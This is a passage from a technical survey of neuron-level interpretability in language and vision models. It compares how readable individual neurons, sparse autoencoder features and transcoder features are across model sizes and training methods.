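where c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the others did not. In Pythia, Rosetta neurons' output vectors increasingly favoured a small set of tokens. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron responded to a single visual feature, based on the 20 images that activated it most strongly. The share judged to do so rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. The test did not cover weaker activations.

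In larger Pythia models, Rosetta neurons responded more often to code and mathematics. All the models had the same training data, so this wasn't because the larger ones had seen more code. One neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model responds specifically to JavaScript. Using its activation to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages gave an F1 score of 0.98. Another neuron that fires on JavaScript but has no match in the other model scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from random selection.

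The researchers explain these trends with a version of the capacity argument. The feature ranked r in importance has importance wᵣ, proportional to r^−β with β > 1, and the network chooses how cleanly to isolate each feature in a neuron, sᵣ, so as to

maximise Σ wᵣ × log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

Here κ is a constant, so the budget for isolating features grows in proportion to the number of neurons. In the best solution, a larger budget isolates some new features but also makes those already isolated cleaner. The number of features clean enough to match across models therefore grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of neurons. The measured values of α correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

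This model assumes that the network represents more features than it has neurons, so its agreement with the data doesn't show that the network has too few neurons for its features. As with the universal neurons in GPT-2, a small or shrinking share of matched neurons doesn't mean that few neurons are readable.

### Image models of different sizes

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger image models are more readable because they have less need for superposition. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two further images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The study covered 767 units from nine models and had more than 1,900 participants.

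The smallest model was GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. When the examples were photographs, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time, and their score hardly depended on the size of the model or its training set. Units in newer designs were, if anything, slightly harder to read than those in GoogLeNet.

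The 80% came from the easiest version of the task, which used the two images that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by using images with slightly less extreme activations. Scores dropped sharply, and participants did little better than guessing when their examples were feature visualisations instead of photographs. Units that were easy to read in the first version often weren't in the harder one.

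The study is weaker evidence about spare room than its title suggests. The largest model had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the models also differed in design, so it is hard to separate the effects of size and design. The task also doesn't measure whether a unit has one meaning. If the nine example images for a cat-and-car unit include both cats and cars, a participant could recognise either without finding anything cats and cars have in common.

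Cammarata made a more direct comparison by training versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that they are broadly legible at every size, though neurons in the small ones represent coarser concepts. One car neuron in a small network covers many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for specific kinds. In terms of the capacity argument, the small networks merged related features instead of making unrelated ones share neurons.

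Cammarata also changed the network's architecture without changing its size or training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. The network's overall size can't explain this difference, but Cammarata writes that the original design made the later layers "overflow", so a shortage of room in those layers may still have contributed.

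These results come from an informal essay and rest on Cammarata's own judgements of what is legible. It's also unclear how far they apply to language models. A small classifier can cover 1,000 classes with coarser concepts such as "car", but a model that predicts text may lose more by merging two names or two phrases.

By contrast, Zimmermann and colleagues found no substantial link between a layer's depth and its score in most models, including the original InceptionV1. This suggests that their task was much easier than naming a unit. People may be able to match pictures to a unit's examples even if they can't say what the examples have in common.

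### Larger models use more neurons per token

Even if every neuron is readable, an explanation of a single prediction may involve too many neurons to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. They kept the most active neurons, set the rest to zero, and found the smallest number they could keep without raising the loss by more than 2.9%. They took this limit from an experiment by Tigges and colleagues on one mixture-of-experts model.

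In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* and Wang et al. (2026), in *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations*, also found that larger models work better with few active neurons. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rose about twentyfold:

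| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The increases aren't directly comparable, because the Gemma 3 models span a 100-fold range of sizes and the Granite models only a fourfold range. Part of the rise comes from depth. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The average number of neurons needed per layer rose about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

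Two features of the test probably inflate the numbers for large models. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase is smaller in absolute terms and therefore a stricter limit. The test also ranks neurons by activation size, which Eswar and colleagues found to be much worse than estimates of each neuron's influence at identifying what a model can do without. A better ranking would probably reduce the number of neurons needed, though it might not change the trend.

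The study measures how many neurons a full explanation of a prediction would have to include, not whether each neuron has a clear meaning. A network's individual neurons could become easier to interpret while its predictions became harder to explain in full.

Mixture-of-experts models may not avoid this problem, even though they have many specialised neurons and use only a few experts on each token. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the selected experts, but they left untouched another expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the share rose to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced it to 12% for the same loss.

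The neurons in experts also look unusually selective, but only on the tokens they receive from the router, the part of the model that chooses the experts. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens first. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

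### Training a network to be readable

Since room alone doesn't guarantee readable neurons, researchers have also tried to train networks in ways that favour them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinearity in an MLP with one called SoLU:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × e^xᵢ / Σⱼ e^xⱼ

The fraction is close to 1 if neuron i has a much larger input than all the others, and small if several neurons have similar inputs. In a layer with eight neurons, if one neuron has an input of 4 and the rest have 0, its activation is about 3.5. If four neurons have an input of 2 and the rest have 0, each of those four has an activation of only about 0.44. The two input vectors have the same length, but SoLU shrinks the second much more. This favors putting each feature on one neuron.

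In randomised, blinded tests, people could quickly interpret 30–40% of neurons in models with a standard nonlinearity and 40–60% in models with SoLU, depending on the size of the model. SoLU on its own made the models worse at predicting text, but adding a normalisation step after it restored most or all of the lost performance.

That step may also have reduced the benefit. Normalisation scales up weak patterns, so in the example above, the four activations of 0.44 end up with the same overall size as the pattern with a single 3.5. A feature spread over many weakly active neurons can therefore still influence the output, but someone who looks only at strong activations will miss it. In its summary of *Softmax Linear Units*, Anthropic warns that the method may make some features more readable by "hiding" others and making those even harder to interpret, so a higher share of readable neurons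 doesn't prove that people understand more of the model.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't easily combine many unrelated inputs, and spreading a concept over many neurons uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere.

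They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss below a fixed limit. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

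The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

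Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. Whether the model closes a nested list with one bracket or two depends on a signal for opening brackets, averaged over all the preceding text. This average should become too small in a very long list, and the model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability failed too, which suggests that they use a similar method.

In the same experiments, Gao and colleagues also made the models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. The wider models predicted text better and had smaller circuits. Extra neurons therefore made these networks easier to read when the training method also limited how the neurons could connect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models were interpretable on their own, far more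 than in dense models.

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, a much larger increase than SoLU requires. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect them ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They have begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense models, with learned translations between the two, and could change a dense model's choice of quotation mark by editing its sparse counterpart.

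Some mixing remained even in the sparse models, especially on harder tasks, where a concept was spread across several neurons that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that layers with millions of neurons instead of thousands might separate these concepts. They also suggest that a small amount of superposition might be useful to a model of any width.

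## Do learned features do better than neurons?

Learned features beat neurons at some tasks, but by less than researchers believed in 2023. They reconstruct a layer's output more accurately and can pick out specific phrases that no neuron singles out. Neurons do about as well in circuits and in tests for broad concepts, and many of the learned features that fire in later layers are near copies of neurons.

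### How a learned dictionary replaces neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the version used by Bricken and colleagues,

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder matrix W_e turns the layer's activations x into feature activations f. The decoder matrix W_d has one column for each feature, which is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction x′. The vectors b_e and b_d are biases. Training minimises

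L = |x − x′|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active on any one token.

In the earlier example with two neurons, French texts lay along the direction (1, 1) and recipes along (1, −1). An SAE could learn these two directions, and a French news story would then activate one feature instead of two neurons. If each direction has length 1, the story adds 1.41 to the penalty, compared with 2 if the SAE copies the neurons. A French recipe adds 2.83 instead of 2. The new directions therefore lower the average penalty only if French recipes are rare enough, so the dictionary depends on the mix of texts as well as on the model.

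A transcoder receives the MLP's input and has to predict its output, so it can stand in for the whole layer. *Sparse Transformer* tested both methods on a model whose true units are known by construction. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower than that of an SAE trained on the MLP's outputs. The transcoder's features also matched the true output vectors better, with an average cosine similarity about 53% higher. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

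An MLP has the same form as a transcoder, with neurons in place of learned features. Its neurons need no extra training, reproduce the layer exactly, and are certainly part of the model. A learned dictionary lacks these advantages and has to offer something to make up for them, so neurons are the natural baseline.

### The case for learned features in 2023

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of their one-layer transformer and mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features. One member of the team rated neurons and features without knowing which was which. He formed an interpretation of each unit and gave it up to 14 points:

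- up to 3 for his confidence in the interpretation
- up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it
- up to 3 for how well the tokens that the unit promoted fitted it
- up to 3 for how specific it was

To avoid judging units only by their strongest activations, the rater scored 412 sets of examples drawn from the whole activation range of 162 neurons and features. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median learned feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

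Features also did better than neurons in a test with the language model Claude. Claude was given a description of a unit and had to judge which tokens the unit promoted. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The team also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. At the median, descriptions of its features predicted activations better than descriptions of the real model's features did. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, which is easy to describe. Human raters still scored the real model's features higher. Readable features are not enough to show that a model uses them. Ablations are better evidence, and removing the Arabic-script feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

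The ratings are strong evidence about that model, but it had only 512 ReLU neurons to process all kinds of text. Current language models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, mostly gated ones.

### Circuits made of neurons

According to Arora and colleagues, earlier circuit studies compared learned features with the wrong neurons. Those studies used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis. Circuits made of activations inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B and also much smaller in two Gemma 2 models.

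The test behaviour was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 sentence pairs to estimate how much each unit influenced this preference. They put the most influential units in the circuit and tested it on 40 other pairs.

If m is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one, the two measures of a circuit are

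faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with everything − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with everything − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every candidate unit is fixed at its average activation, and "with only the circuit" means that only the units outside the circuit are fixed this way. Suppose m is 4.5 in the normal model and 0.5 with nothing, a difference of 4. If m is 4.1 with only the circuit, faithfulness is (4.1 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.9. If m is 0.9 without the circuit, completeness is (0.9 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

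Completeness reveals backup mechanisms that faithfulness misses. A circuit containing only one of two copies of the same mechanism could have perfect faithfulness, but its completeness would be close to 1.

When influence was estimated with integrated gradients, the usual method, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Integrated gradients works much like the method for finding knowledge neurons. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for the given input and so needs one backward pass through the network instead of ten.

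RelP also avoids counting a gated neuron's output twice. If the gate reading is 3 and the input reading is 2, their product is 6. The ordinary calculation multiplies each reading by its gradient, which credits 6 to the gate and another 6 to the input. RelP halves both credits, so they add up to 6.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama 3.1 8B, which closed the remaining gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. If anything, the comparison favored the SAEs, because their circuits could include an error term, which contains whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct and has no interpretation.

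A circuit of 200 neurons is small, but it isn't a complete explanation. The same neuron at two positions in a sentence is counted as two units, and the test leaves attention running. There are also many more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

A small circuit may still be hard to interpret, so Arora and colleagues also examined how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were meaningful. These 23 fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier researchers had found the same categories in a different model by using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can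 write to several later layers.

Scaling the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. These interventions show that the selected neurons matter. But the researchers chose the 23 partly for their clear descriptions, so the example doesn't show how readable the other 234 are.

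### Neurons on a benchmark for autoencoders

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, evaluated neurons with SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. They used all of a layer's neurons in one version and kept only the ten with the largest activations on each token in another. The results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B include:

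| Units | Score for automatic descriptions | Detecting concepts | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 0.85 | 64% |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Ten neurons per token | 0.77 | 0.77 | 16% |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.80 | 100% |

The description score measures how well a language model can use a description of a unit to predict whether it fires, which is easier than simulating its exact activation. Ye and colleagues concluded that neurons are nearly as interpretable as learned features. Keeping ten neurons per token almost eliminated the difference in description scores between neurons and learned features, but those ten reproduce only 16% of the variation in the layer's output.

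In the last row, neurons with random weights scored only 0.03 below trained neurons on both descriptions and concept detection, and above the ten-neuron version on concept detection. These tests can't be very sensitive to what a model has learned, so similar scores for neurons and SAEs are weak evidence that the two are equally good. Learned features had a larger advantage in separating properties that occur together, such as gender and profession, but Ye and colleagues found those scores highly unstable.

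They also had one of the researchers judge 50 units of each kind from their ten top-activating texts, without knowing where the units came from:

| Units | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, ten per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

These ratings don't show the large gap that Bricken and colleagues found between neurons and SAE features. The rater couldn't read most units of either kind. The rater also looked only at top activations, and so couldn't see whether weaker ones fitted the same pattern. Transcoder features were easier to read, mainly because more of them responded to surface patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

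Ye and colleagues then compared the transcoder's output directions with those of the neurons. For 66% of transcoder features, no neuron had a cosine similarity above 0.3, while only 3% had a match above 0.9. The researchers couldn't tell whether the unmatched features were simpler parts of what the neurons compute or artifacts of the transcoder.

### Learned features that are near copies of neurons

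Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made the comparison stricter by requiring a feature to match the same neuron in both its input and output directions. A gated neuron seems to lack a single input direction because it multiplies two readings. But its activation rises fastest in roughly the direction

(input reading) × w_gate + (gate reading) × w_in

If the readings are about equally large, this is close to w_in + w_gate for the positive pole and w_in − w_gate for the negative pole. Each pole therefore has its own input direction to compare with a transcoder's features.

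The researchers counted a feature as a neuron feature if both cosine similarities exceeded 0.6, or 0.7 in stricter tests. Such matches are very unlikely to arise by chance. In Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, even the best of 20,480 random directions would typically have a similarity below 0.1.

They examined 13 open transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In many of them, neuron features accounted for over half of all feature firings in the later layers, but the share depended on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.6, the share two thirds of the way through the models ranged from 38% to 83%. With a cutoff of 0.7, the average share over the second half of the layers ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in seven of the 13 transcoders.

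Neuron features make up a much smaller share of the dictionary than of its firings. In one Gemma 3 4B transcoder, they were 9% of the features but accounted for 64% of firings, so they fired about 18 times as often as the others on average. This difference helps to reconcile the result with Neel Nanda's early replication of Bricken and colleagues' work, which found that only about 4% of SAE features were explained well by a single neuron.

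To see which features were more than accidents of training, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They did this for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that appeared in both:

| Dictionary size | Features that recurred | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
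| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Even in the dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, close to the 20,480 poles of the layer's neurons. Many of the others had barely moved from their random starting directions.

These results came from transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active on each token. JumpReLU transcoders instead give each feature its own learned threshold. One with a dictionary of 262,000 features had about 67,000 recurring features, of which at most a fifth were neuron features. The researchers don't explain what the rest represent. Their claim that recurring features are mostly neuron features therefore holds for the fixed-number transcoders but not for JumpReLU.

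Transcoder features that nearly copy a neuron can still be easier to read than the neuron itself. In the same layer, the typical neuron feature fired only about a third as often as its neuron, even when the researchers counted the neuron as active only if it was among the 32 strongest on a token. The transcoder may help partly by applying a stricter threshold, which removes weaker activations that don't fit the main meaning.

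The researchers' readability test supports this explanation. They showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked which unit a new excerpt activated. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but clearly worse when they came from the whole range of activations. Like the image-model test described earlier, this test doesn't require a unit to have only one meaning.

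### Reconstructing a layer and preserving its predictions

Transcoders reproduce a layer's output better than the same number of neurons does. The usual measure is

reconstruction error = Σ |y − y′|² / Σ |y − average y|²

where y is the MLP's true output and y′ is the substitute. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the error exceeded 1, probably in part because this model applies an unusual normalisation after the MLP. The earlier measurements by inneratom-ai also suggest that a few dozen neurons per layer are too few, since the Gemma 3 models needed hundreds or thousands per layer to keep their loss nearly unchanged.

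A less accurate reconstruction can better preserve the model's predictions, because some errors lie in directions that later layers hardly use. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to correct the output of the selected neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, even though the reconstruction error remained higher.

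This advantage depends on the trained map, so it can't be attributed to neurons alone. The researchers also trained the map partly to reduce the divergence they used for scoring. Giving the transcoders a similar correction would make the comparison fairer.

Another test, which needed no learned correction, compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes to a given input change the output. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The transcoder's neuron features alone reached the same value, while all its other features together reached only about 0.05. In the later layers, an equal number of actual neurons did at least as well as the whole transcoder.

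So in late layers, the transcoder features that copy neurons follow the MLP's local computation best. The test covers only small changes, and the other features might matter more under larger ones. In attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through many layers, the Gemma transcoders still accounted for more of the prediction than neurons did at 10 to 100 units per token, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active did not.

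Case studies also found overlap between neurons and learned features. For example, the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had counterparts among transcoder features. Ablating the contributions of those features reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### Phrases and early layers

Single neurons are good detectors of broad concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one-unit probes for 113 properties of text, including sentiment, programming languages and toxicity. In all eight models, neurons had a higher average AUC than transcoder features, by 0.01 to 0.07. Unlike Ye and colleagues, they treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

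Learned features did better than neurons when the concept was a particular pair of words. The researchers tested 1,500 phrases, such as "social security" and "public health", in the first six layers, using negative examples that contained only one of the two words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, one transcoder feature reached an average AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.891 for one neuron. With eight units, the scores were almost equal, at 0.996 for features and 0.991 for neurons.

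A high AUC doesn't mean that the unit is dedicated to the phrase, so they also checked whether the text that most activated the chosen unit contained it:

| Model | Learned features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.7% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (mixture of experts) | not tested | 20.1% |

Like the compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, these neurons could distinguish "social security" from its near misses but responded more strongly to something else. The share of phrases that learned features match also depends heavily on training. A standard transcoder for Qwen 3 4B had about the same AUC as the one in the table but matched only 2.6%.

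Dedicated phrase features are useful for finding phrases in text, but it's uncertain whether the model itself has them. Training a transcoder to be sparse encourages it to give a common phrase its own feature, even if the model spreads that phrase over several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski themselves are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

The case for learned features is still strongest in early layers. Neuron features made up at most a third of the early-layer nodes in the attribution graphs, compared with about 40% or more in late layers. The researchers suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which fits the signs of phrase superposition that Gurnee and colleagues found in the first quarter of the Pythia models. But the experiment with pairs of transcoders covered only layer 22, so it doesn't show whether the early features that don't match neurons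 would recur.

Later layers also have concepts with no dedicated neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, but none is dedicated to the colour. The transcoder's features for "red" combine two to four neurons each, so they stay close to the model's own units while giving a clearer description in this case than the individual neurons do.

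### Features built from groups of neurons

Researchers can also look for such combinations directly. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, collected MLP activations in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximated it as

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a group of neurons with a weight for each, and Y records how strongly each group is present on each token. The entries of Y can't be negative, and the method keeps only the largest weights in Z. In the example of French texts and recipes, it could factor the activations of a French news story, an English recipe and a French recipe like this:

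| | French story | English recipe | French recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activations | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Strength of group (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strength of group (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers learned between 100 and 400 groups per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small. A language model described each group based on the tokens where it was strongest, then wrote new sentences, some that expressed the described concept and some that didn't. More than three quarters of the groups were a better match for the sentences that expressed their concept. The groups detected concepts about as well as published SAEs with many more features.

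The groups of neurons did better at steering than both SAEs and a standard method that uses labelled examples to find a direction for each concept. Steering means amplifying a feature while the model writes and checking whether the concept appears in fluent text. The groups for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. A label for a shared neuron could describe weekdays in general but not distinguish Monday from Tuesday.

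### The cost of training a dictionary

Neurons come with the model, but a dictionary must be trained, usually separately for each layer. A transcoder with 262,144 features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B has about 1.3 billion weights, because each feature needs an input vector and an output vector of 2,560 numbers each. Transcoders of this size for all 34 layers would have about 46 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the model. Bricken and colleagues warned in 2023 that training an SAE could cost more than training the original model. Ye and colleagues found it too expensive, on an academic budget, to train transcoders for every layer of a 9-billion-parameter model.

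Published dictionaries save other researchers from training their own, but only for the models they cover. Someone who wants to follow a model through training would need new dictionaries along the way, whereas its neurons are available at every checkpoint.

It therefore makes sense to start with neurons when tracing a behaviour through the later layers, and to train a dictionary only if the neurons leave something important unexplained. A dictionary is easier to justify for finding specific phrases, studying early layers or reconstructing a layer's output with few active units.

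Transcoders are hardest to justify for mixture-of-experts models because they need so many features. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend dictionaries at least four times as wide as the layer they replace. Each layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B has about 92,000 neurons across its experts, so a transcoder would need almost 370,000 features per layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders for such models in practice.

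## How much of a large language model can be read neuron by neuron?

Researchers can now write a short, fairly accurate description of most neurons in the models they have studied, as long as they concentrate on strong activations. It is much less certain how much of a model's behaviour those descriptions explain. Most of the evidence comes from four results published in October and November 2026, and each counts something different:

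| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Poles of neurons in Qwen3-32B | About 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Most have one dominant function |
| Shone and Dunlap | Cases in which a neuron adds to the residual stream | About 1% or fewer add two unrelated concepts at once |
| Shilov and colleagues | Prompts given to Llama 3.1 8B | On 10.3%, a small group of neurons explains at least one layer's contribution |

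The 90% and 10.3% figures are compatible, because nine in ten of a model's poles could have clear labels while the model still makes most of its predictions through combinations of neurons that nobody has worked out.

### One main job for most poles

The 90% comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that another 7% or so of its poles have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 918,000 poles, 2–4% would still be between 18,000 and 37,000 poles.

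"One main job" is a broad category that includes poles with small related offshoots, which Cammarata attributes to recursive generalization. A neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the Titanic activates weakly for other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Raters might disagree about whether each of these has a single job with offshoots or several jobs.

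The share therefore depends on how far into the weak activations a rater looks, and raters commonly set the limit in one of two ways. Suppose a neuron's activation is between 6 and 10 on 200 tokens about the Titanic and below 2 on the other 999,800 tokens in a sample. A rater who reads the top 1% of activations will see 10,000 tokens, 98% of which have nothing to do with the Titanic, while one who reads only activations above half the neuron's maximum will see just the 200. Cammarata is wary of applying one standard to all neurons and prefers to follow each neuron's own range. When he considered only strong activations, about 97% of the poles he had examined closely were not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples were small.

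Choices like these can change a result even when everyone has the same data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a study in which different neuroscience groups analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question and reached different conclusions. Cammarata treats his number as a rough indication. He once removed it from the essay but put it back because early reviewers felt lost without it.

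### Most of the effect comes from strong activations

If weak activations hardly affect the model, a label that covers only the strong ones is good enough for many purposes. Tigges and colleagues tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons between them. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss in predicting text rose by 2.9%.

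If the normal loss were 2.00, it would rise to about 2.06, so the model would typically give the right next token about 6% less probability than before. Because the loss is an average, it would also rise by this amount if 95% of predictions were unaffected and the right token lost more than two thirds of its probability in the other 5%.

The researchers also found that a single neuron has most of its influence on later parts of the network when its activation is above the 97th percentile of its own values or below the 3rd. This supports the practice of reading the two extremes and paying less attention to the middle.

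A random-direction baseline tests whether any set of axes would give the same result. It rotates the layer's axes, so that each new coordinate mixes many neurons, and repeats the test. The rotated activations should roughly follow a bell curve. In that case, the strongest 7.8% of coordinates would hold only about 38% of the total squared activation, and setting the rest to zero would remove most of the layer's signal. Arbitrary directions are therefore unlikely to produce the same small rise in loss.

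The 7.8% figure excludes the shared expert, which processes every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai put the share at about 18%, or 12% when ranking all the active neurons together. The 18% figure implies that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons, since (320 + 500) / (4,096 + 500) ≈ 18%. At 12%, the model is still sparse, but a full account of one token would have to cover about 550 neurons per layer, not 320.

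### Counting functions instead of topics

To count a neuron's meanings, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons it affected, rather than comparing the texts that activate the neuron. The connections traced for each activation form a subcircuit. The researchers then cluster each neuron's subcircuits and call each cluster a mode.

Suppose a neuron fires just before the word "boat" in both a story about the Titanic and an article about fishing. Sorting the texts by topic would give the neuron two meanings. Clustering its subcircuits gives it one mode if mostly the same neurons drive and use the activation in both texts, and two modes if separate sets of neurons do, even if both texts are about ships.

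Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. When a neuron had several important modes, there were few enough for the researchers to describe each one. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions, which is weaker than claiming that every neuron has one meaning.

The number of modes also depends on the clustering method, which might find a few groups in almost any data. Tigges and colleagues therefore use random directions as baselines. A random direction combines contributions from many neurons, so different neurons should drive it on different texts, and its subcircuits should fall into many clusters. A low number of modes per neuron is evidence that neurons are natural units only if random directions have more.

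Causal analyses need this comparison too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists them among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the earlier study of BERT, people found patterns in the top-activating sentences for random directions as often as in those for single units.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

A description of a neuron should let someone who has never seen its activations predict them. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, then gave the descriptions to another model and tested that model in three ways.

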